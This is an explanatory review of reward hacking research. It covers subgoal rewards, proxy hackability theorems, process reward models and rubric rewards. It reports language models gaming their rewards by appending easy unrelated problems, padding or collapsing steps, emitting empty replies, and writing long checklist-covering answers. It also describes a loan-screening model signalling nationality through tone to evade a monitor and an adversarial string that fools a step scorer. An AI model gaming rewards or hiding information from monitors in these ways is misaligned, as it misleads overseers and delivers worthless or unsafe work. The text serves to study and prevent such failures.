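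The same bonus can also make things worse. Suppose that a side path would get the parcel to the door intact at step 32 and that the customer doesn't care about the gate. Leaving aside the pick-up bonus, which both routes earn, the side path returns 0.725 and the gate route returns 0.747, so the bonus would lead the robot to take the slower route.

A small mistake of this kind can have very large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of taking it to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. There it can stay, or go on to the final goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

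Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 at each step and the final goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step. If the designer mistakenly rewards the intermediate state with 5, a twentieth of the final reward, staying there earns 5 per step and going round earns 105/102, or 1.03. The best policy is then to stay in the intermediate state, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Even a reward of 1 would be enough to cause this, because going round would then earn only 0.99 per step.

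This is possible because the environment lets the agent occupy the subgoal as often as it likes but reach the final goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose treatment includes having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. The system gets no more reward from a patient who is cured and leaves, so a reward for short periods of resistance could favour repeating them for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for the three-state example and leave a more general version to future work.

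They also show how such rewards can arise without anyone writing them by hand. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short clips they prefer. People tend to favour the clip that ends in a more promising position, and the standard method counts that better position as immediate reward. Under idealised assumptions, with clips one step long, the learned reward equals the optimal value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, maximising this learned reward again leads to the worst policy.

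Optimal values are the ideal potential for shaping but can work very badly as a reward. Shaping rewards only changes in value, whereas the learned reward gives the agent the full value again at every step, so the agent can collect more by staying in a high-value state. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

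### When the list is incomplete

Even if no subgoal can earn more than it should, the list of subgoals may leave something out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy is safe to optimise. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, so it is hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders.

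Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. Some improvements earn no reward, but a worse result never earns more than a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both other rooms.

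Getting the weights wrong can have the same effect. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room cleaned. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues give a rough rule: a designer can safely leave out details if, taken together, they matter less than any single detail on the list. With ten equally important subgoals, a designer could therefore safely leave out one, but not two. On the hospital ward, a list that included recording the time of a dose but left out confirming the patient's identity would fail badly, because it would rank a nurse who did only the recording above one who did only the identity check.

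The rule also assumes that each subgoal contributes separately and that a robot either always or never completes a given subgoal. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, although their true scores are 1 and 1.9. This proxy seemed safe, but it is hackable because it ranks the worse robot higher.

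This is an instance of a general theorem. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. The true reward with potential-based shaping is unhackable because shaping doesn't change how policies are ranked, but a proxy that rewards an incomplete list of subgoals is generally hackable.

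Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversals involve behaviour that no learner would find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely or how bad the trouble would be.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn in a simulation. Even a correct reward can lead to bad behaviour if the simulation is wrong, for instance if parcels in it never break. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, it is essentially unavoidable that the simulation ranks some policies in the opposite order from the real world. It also corrects a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, that a finite set of policies always allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy. This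 fails in the unusual case where the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. When the simulation is wrong, even a finite set offers no such guarantee, though an approximate form of safety holds if the agent plans over a short enough horizon.

### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how bad the outcome can be when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that objective. They prove that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum, because the robot can always reduce those attributes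 further to gain more of the mentioned ones.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

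Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0:

| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective at first raised the true value from 16 to 20, because it meant trading something plentiful that the designers had left out for something scarce that they had included. Continuing to pursue the same objective then lowered the true value below 16.

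The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can fall below any given level under two further conditions. An attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses.

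When a list of subgoals leaves one out, the assumptions suggest checking whether the missing subgoal competes with the listed ones for time, money or attention. If it does, it is at risk of neglect. On the ward, confirming a patient's identity takes time that a nurse could spend on scored tasks, unlike the colour of the curtains. It also matters how bad the results of neglect could be. Skipping identity checks can kill a patient, which is far worse than the ugly report that might result from leaving page layout unscored.

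Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. In one, the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, so any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. This is hard to enforce when nobody can list those attributes. In another, people keep revising the objective so that it contains whatever they currently value most relative to its cost. This produces improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the recommendation example, the time to revise is the midway point, when all four attributes are worth the same at the margin. Designers who turn a task analysis into a reward once and never revise it would miss that point.

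Economists had studied this problem in the workplace. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If more effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. For instance, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. The best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) more broadly compares specifying an AI system's task to writing a contract that can't cover every eventuality.

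The fixed wage doesn't carry over well to machines. It works only if employees do some useful work without a bonus, out of habit, pride or interest. A system that learns purely from reward has no such motivation, and it would learn nothing from a constant reward.

### How far to optimise

In the recommendation example, pursuing the objective helped only up to the halfway point, which suggests stopping early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true return first rises and then falls as training pushes harder on a proxy. They generated small environments, including grids, cliffs and trees, with random true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true return fell from its peak in 19.3% of their experiments. Nobody designed these proxies to capture an intention, so the figure doesn't estimate how often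 carefully chosen subgoals would fail.

In their geometric explanation, a policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return rises at first. Once the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may still raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. This is more likely later in training and when the angle between the two rewards is larger.

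Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for when to stop training, and they prove that it avoids the fall in true reward. Because the true reward is unknown, applying the rule requires some idea of how far the proxy might be from it. If the proxy is closer than assumed, stopping early also gives up any further improvement that training would have brought.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more drastic conclusion about very capable agents, which they model as knowing their environment and perfectly maximising a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They define a catastrophe as a result well below what a policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve. Under their conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what is desirable to avoid one. Random or simple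 behaviour is safe. A clumsy coding agent at an electricity company, for instance, would struggle to get a change accepted and would be even less likely to bring down the grid. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

A list of subgoals supplies more information than a single final goal, but this result can still apply even though the subgoals come earlier. In the paper, an outcome can be an entire history of observations, so a reward for states reached along the way is still an outcome reward. The result doesn't cover objectives based directly on the agent's actions, such as imitating people. But those objectives require the designer to know which actions are good, while a designer could reward the outcome of curing cancer without knowing how to find a cure.

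## Does judging each step stop language models from gaming?

Researchers often use a process reward model to judge the reasoning that language models write out. This second model reads a problem and a partly written solution, then scores the latest step. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole solution.

### How a step gets its score

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and the labels can mean different things. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

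A cheaper way to label steps needs no annotators. A program has a model finish a partial solution many times, then labels the latest step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these labels, which estimate a step's contribution to the final answer, from labels for whether the step itself is correct. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" but usually corrects itself on the next line, the wrong step still gets a high label.

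Designers can use the scores to select the best of many solutions or to train the model. Uesato and colleagues had their model write 96 candidates for each step and continue from the highest-scoring one, then trained it to imitate the finished solutions. In standard reinforcement learning, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of the steps after it, and training makes a step more likely if its credit is above average.

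### The early evidence

Uesato and colleagues tested both uses. The last column below is the share of right answers that the model reached with at least one wrong step.

| How the model learned | Scorer used to select answers | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
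| Imitating human solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome scorer | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the step scorer | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The largest gap is between the first row and the rest. The model in that row had learned only from five worked examples in its prompt and from whether its final answers were right. Supervising the process therefore mattered, but most of the benefit came from imitating human solutions. Replacing the outcome scorer with a step scorer made little difference. The 3.5% figure would be 0.5% counting only mistakes that both human raters saw, and 6.5% counting any that either saw, so a gap of one percentage point means little.

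The results may be similar partly because the outcome scorer had also learned, to some extent, to judge steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warn that it may be specific to their set of problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for step scoring. On harder competition problems, a scorer chose among 1,860 solutions from a model based on GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, the step scorer's choice was right 78.2% of the time and the outcome scorer's 72.4%. But this tested only selection, so it is not evidence that a model trained against step scores wouldn't game them. In the later comparisons that Liu and colleagues review, step scorers usually choose better solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement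 learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Paying for the wrong thing

Lightman and colleagues' dataset required people to label 800,000 steps in solutions to 12,000 problems. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced the annotators with a language model that checked each step 16 times and took a majority vote. On 788 steps that the researchers also labelled, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. They used these votes to train a judge that explains what it finds in each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no for the whole solution. They then used the judge to train a maths model under several reward formulas, and the model gamed almost every formula, each in a different way.

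The simplest formula was r = y, where y is 1 if the judge's final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, asked how many minutes a walk would take, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. It received full marks because the judge evaluated the appended problem. Within 50 to 100 rounds of training, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. Judging the steps did not prevent this. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, the same collapse came later, at about round 400.

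Another formula added credit for the share of correct steps:

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here k is the number of steps that the judge marks correct and n is the total. The model learned to cut its work into more steps. A solution with one wrong step out of 19 earns 0.379 from the first term, and one with one wrong step out of 39 earns 0.390. The training method can amplify this small gain because it compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences by their spread. If all 16 get the same verdict, only k/n separates them. On one problem, the model used 19 steps at round 80 and 39 at round 270. Both solutions were right, although one step in the longer one listed 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, and the model had to rule it out afterwards.

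Solutions grew even longer under a formula that ignored any step whose mark disagreed with the final verdict. The formula was supposed to stop the model from learning from wrong steps in successful solutions. But as the solutions got longer, the judge missed more of the errors, so the formula ignored fewer steps.

A formula from earlier work had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps, and compared these scores across all the solutions. A correct step therefore earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a single-step solution, and the model learned to put everything into one step. The judge still tried to divide the text into parts, but it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the high score.

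To stop the appended problems, Rahman and colleagues gave no reward unless a solution had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. For the reward formulas that led to very long or single-step solutions, they mention penalties on steps but do not say how these were calculated. Apart from the format rule, their main result uses r = y, so the reward depended only on the judge's verdict on the whole solution, even though the judge examined every step. The maths model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on whether its answers matched the known ones.

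The judge's explanations seem to have mattered more than the division into steps. On three of the tests, models averaged 41.1% when trained with a judge that explained its marks, 34.0% with one that marked steps without explaining, and 33.5% with one that gave only a verdict. The formula that ignored mismatched steps reached 44.0%, so explicit step rewards can improve results further once the loopholes are closed.

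### Adding the scores or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main cause of such gaming is adding up step scores. They propose using the lowest score instead, as researchers already did when selecting among finished solutions. One false step invalidates a proof, even if all the other steps are correct.

Suppose that a solution has three steps: a plan, an equation and a calculation. The plan scores 0.6, the equation 0.5 and the calculation −0.4, because it is wrong. The table compares this solution with three alternatives:

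| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, equation, wrong calculation | 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| The same, with the plan restated twice | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Plan, equation, correct but clumsy calculation | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Plan only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the scores are added, a wrong solution with a repetitive plan beats a right one. Taking the minimum instead ranks the right solution higher, and repetition gains nothing. Within the first solution, the sum gives the plan 0.7, the equation 0.1 and the calculation −0.4, so training encourages planning and discourages calculating. The minimum gives all three steps −0.4, much as an outcome reward would penalize all three.

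In the experiments, training with the sum collapsed after 25 rounds. The model learned to think about problems without solving them, and by round 80 its average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 rounds. The best version of the model did about as well as one trained on checked answers, and on one test it reached the same accuracy in only about 30% as many rounds.

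But the last row of the table is a problem for the minimum too, because a model that stops after a sound plan never makes the mistake that would lower its score. At round 270, the model trained with the minimum began to produce replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all, and received high rewards for them. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it rated each opening without any information about whether more text followed. The same collapse happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. Cheng and colleagues report test results for each model's best saved version, so those results do not show the collapse.

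To remedy this, the researchers checked the final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training became stable and the average rose to 53.3%, although nearly all of the improvement came from one test. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores, the model started to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five rounds.

Other researchers have kept the sum of step scores but modified it. Liu and colleagues describe a method that caps high step scores so that they can't accumulate, then rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, much as potential-based shaping does.

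### Fluent nonsense

A better way of combining step scores can't help if the scores are wrong. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how easily publicly available process reward models can be fooled. They used two sizes of Skywork, a model that estimates the chance of success at each step, and took its last score as the overall score. They also used a Qwen model that looks for the first error, and took its lowest step score as the overall score.

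The researchers first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Changes that ruined the logic had less consistent effects. When they inserted an unfounded assumption, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average and Skywork's by only 0.15. When they removed the question, Qwen's score fell by just 0.07.

Next they searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), optimised on eight solutions, raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On eight solutions to problems from another year, it raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. The string was mostly connecting words, such as "therefore" and "thus", and formatting. The larger Skywork model's score barely changed, and Qwen's did not rise reliably, perhaps because inserted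 text can raise a minimum score only by raising the score of the worst step.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition, with step scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached its maximum within 100 rounds and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop. Using the minimum had made it harder to raise Qwen's score by adding text, but easy to get a high score by writing almost nothing, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

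The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems to find out what Skywork had been rewarding. The average score had risen from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after, and rewording cut it to 0.47. They attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% may not reflect better mathematics, since the model solved so few problems.

This was a harsh test because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve hardly any AIME problems. It had few correct solutions to learn from, so gaming was the easiest way to increase its reward. A stronger model on easier problems might have improved for a while before it started gaming, as Cheng and colleagues' model did. But it would be unwise to count on this, because people are most likely to want step scores for problems where correct answers are rare or hard to check.

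### Optimising each step alone

In all these experiments, the scorer judged single steps but the training rewarded combinations of them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which trains a system to choose each step for that step's reward alone, with no credit for later rewards. An overseer supplies the foresight by including in each step's reward an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

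MONA targets gaming that requires at least two steps. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the task they covered. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the code then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the judge's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy.

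That is roughly what happened. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but easy tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the good tests. Both methods gave the model the same feedback on every step, so judging each step was not enough to prevent the gaming. MONA prevented it by stopping later rewards from influencing earlier steps.

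In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It summarised the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

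The monitor had little to do with this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, yet the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes one. Liu and colleagues cite other work in which researchers trained a model against a monitor of its written reasoning, and warn that such a model may learn to hide its gaming.

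The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. Its approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which few designers have. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but they could still find a planning distance at which it learned the task without learning to block the camera.

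MONA will probably keep a system from ever finding a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, because the system learns only steps an overseer can appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose gaming they thought people could still detect and correct. MONA also does not prevent gaming within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The researchers therefore advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. This rule for when to stop dividing a task resembles the one in hierarchical task analysis, but is based on what the overseer can judge.

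Approval can also be misled. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application higher approval if a fixed copy of the model then made the right loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to it. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, since basing it on observed results allows the gaming to return. This rules out step labels made by finishing a solution many times and counting the right answers. Many process reward models learn from such labels, so a designer can't use one of them in MONA and expect the same protection.

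Asking more capable advisers for their predictions is risky for a similar reason. If an overseer set up a prediction market on the loan decisions, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet that the application would succeed. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

### Milestones for agents

Agents that search the web or use other software need feedback on long tasks, and their steps are harder to judge than lines of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so researchers have to estimate it from the outcome. The same kind of estimate undid MONA's protection. For models that look up documents as they reason, *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a judge to check whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.

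Liu and colleagues describe several methods that reward an agent for subgoals along the way to finishing a task. TGPO scores a web agent's actions on progress towards a subgoal, validity and redundancy, which could stop the agent from repeating a subgoal for more reward. HISR divides a long interaction into segments and uses hindsight to decide which subgoals deserve more reward. ARBOR, for search agents, adds step scores to the basic reward when the outcomes provide no training signal, for instance because every attempt failed. These methods address the problem of sparse rewards, and better task results alone are not evidence that the subgoals resist gaming.

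*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned judge with ordinary programs that check each step against a declared specification. For example, a step that should return a list of dates would fail if it returned a paragraph. Fluent writing can't change the result, but the programs check only what is in the specification.

### Step rewards, outcome checks or both

Public evidence about what the leading laboratories do is patchy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, mainly on checks of the final result, and Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Researchers elsewhere often combine outcome and step rewards, as *VeriGate* proposes. In several methods that Liu and colleagues review, step scores count only if the outcome passes a check. Posterior-GRPO, for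 instance, rewards a programming model's reasoning only if its code works, and PAPO uses step scores only to rank correct answers.

A team at Alibaba uses this arrangement to train judge models, which compare two responses and pick the better one. A judge can get this right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in strong models. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely, they rarely saw right answers with invalid reasoning. Process rewards may therefore be most useful where the outcome is easy to guess.

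Wang and colleagues give a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human's. A persuasive critique can't compensate for a wrong choice. In their tests, models trained with the bonus chose more accurately than models trained on the choice alone. Basing the bonus on the share of the human's points that the model mentioned tended to cause gaming, presumably because a critique that lists every conceivable fault will include the real ones. The team chose a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points.

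## What happens when quality is broken into a checklist?

Responses other than critiques can also be rewarded for mentioning the right points. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one particular prompt, and a judge model marks which of them a response meets. Designers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites the DeepSeek and Kimi teams among those working with rubrics, and warns that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

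### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the criteria as "modular, interpretable subgoals". For most of their experiments, a language model read an expert-quality answer to a medical or scientific question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria from it. It labelled each one, and the researchers gave each label a weight: 1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

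r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A response that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses another essential one scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

Asking the judge for a single mark out of ten is simpler than using a checklist, but nobody can tell which qualities earn a high mark, and a small judge may not apply the right criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size they tried were better at identifying the preferred of two medical answers when given a rubric, and that the smallest judges improved most.

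Rubrics also helped in training. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained on plain marks out of ten scored 23.9%, and one trained on marks for similarity to a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training on physicians' rubrics raised the score to 34.8%, and training on rubrics from a language model that had seen the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. When the language model wrote rubrics without seeing the reference answer, the score was only 32.0%.

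In all three of those rubric results, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one mark instead of computing a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts, but most later work uses the sum. HealthBench also scores responses against checklists, so a high score there could partly reflect skill at covering lists. However, the same training method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test with no rubric.

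### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge credits something the response doesn't do, or because the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same criteria, so any disagreement with the training judge had to come from the judging.

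Every 25 rounds of training, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three frontier judges. With the weak judge, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise with the weak judge in medicine, so the effect is not limited to small models.

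The judges made three kinds of errors. Suppose a criterion requires the response to tell a patient to stop taking a drug and call a doctor. In 36% of errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that told the patient to stop the drug but didn't mention calling a doctor. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, for example by inferring that advice from a warning about side effects. In the other 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting any discussion of the drug's risks. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

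The other problem remained even with better judging. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they could not. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

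Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics explains this. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

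This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. The judges without a rubric also had instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it probably made the untrained model's shorter answers look better than a neutral instruction would have.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

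*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the damage comes from adding up the verdicts on individual criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training optimises. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

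Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was to avoid a wordy referral that could distract the user from seeking care.

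The researchers call the mechanism compensation. When the score is a sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby gives 2 points for the right decision about urgent care, 1 for mentioning fluids and 1 for explaining how to take a temperature. The table compares the weighted sum with a conjunction, which gives a reward only if the response meets all three criteria.

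| Response | Weighted sum | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, both easy points | 1 | 1 |
| Right decision, neither easy point | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong decision, both easy points | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the model makes the right decision one time in five and never mentions the easy points. Its average reward under the sum is 0.1. If it starts including both easy points every time, the average rises to 0.6, although its decisions are no better. Doubling its rate of right decisions would then add only another 0.1, and is much harder to learn. Under the conjunction, a model that always includes the easy points averages 0.2, and doubling its rate of right decisions doubles its reward. Further reminders cannot raise the average above the rate of right decisions.

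Requiring an answer to pass every check also has drawbacks. The short, correct answer that would be most useful to a parent earns no reward if it omits the fluids. Rewards are also so rare early in training that a learner may have little to learn from.

To find out whether compensation was really responsible, the researchers changed one thing at a time. All the models in this table except the untrained one learned from the same medical prompts:

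| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 |

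Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely helped. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points.

The choice of evaluating judge doesn't explain the loss either. A judge from a different company ranked the models in nearly the same order. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and the other did so in 94%. However, all the training rewards were based on one small model's verdicts, and the controls don't show how much of the loss came from that model's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest the share could be considerable.

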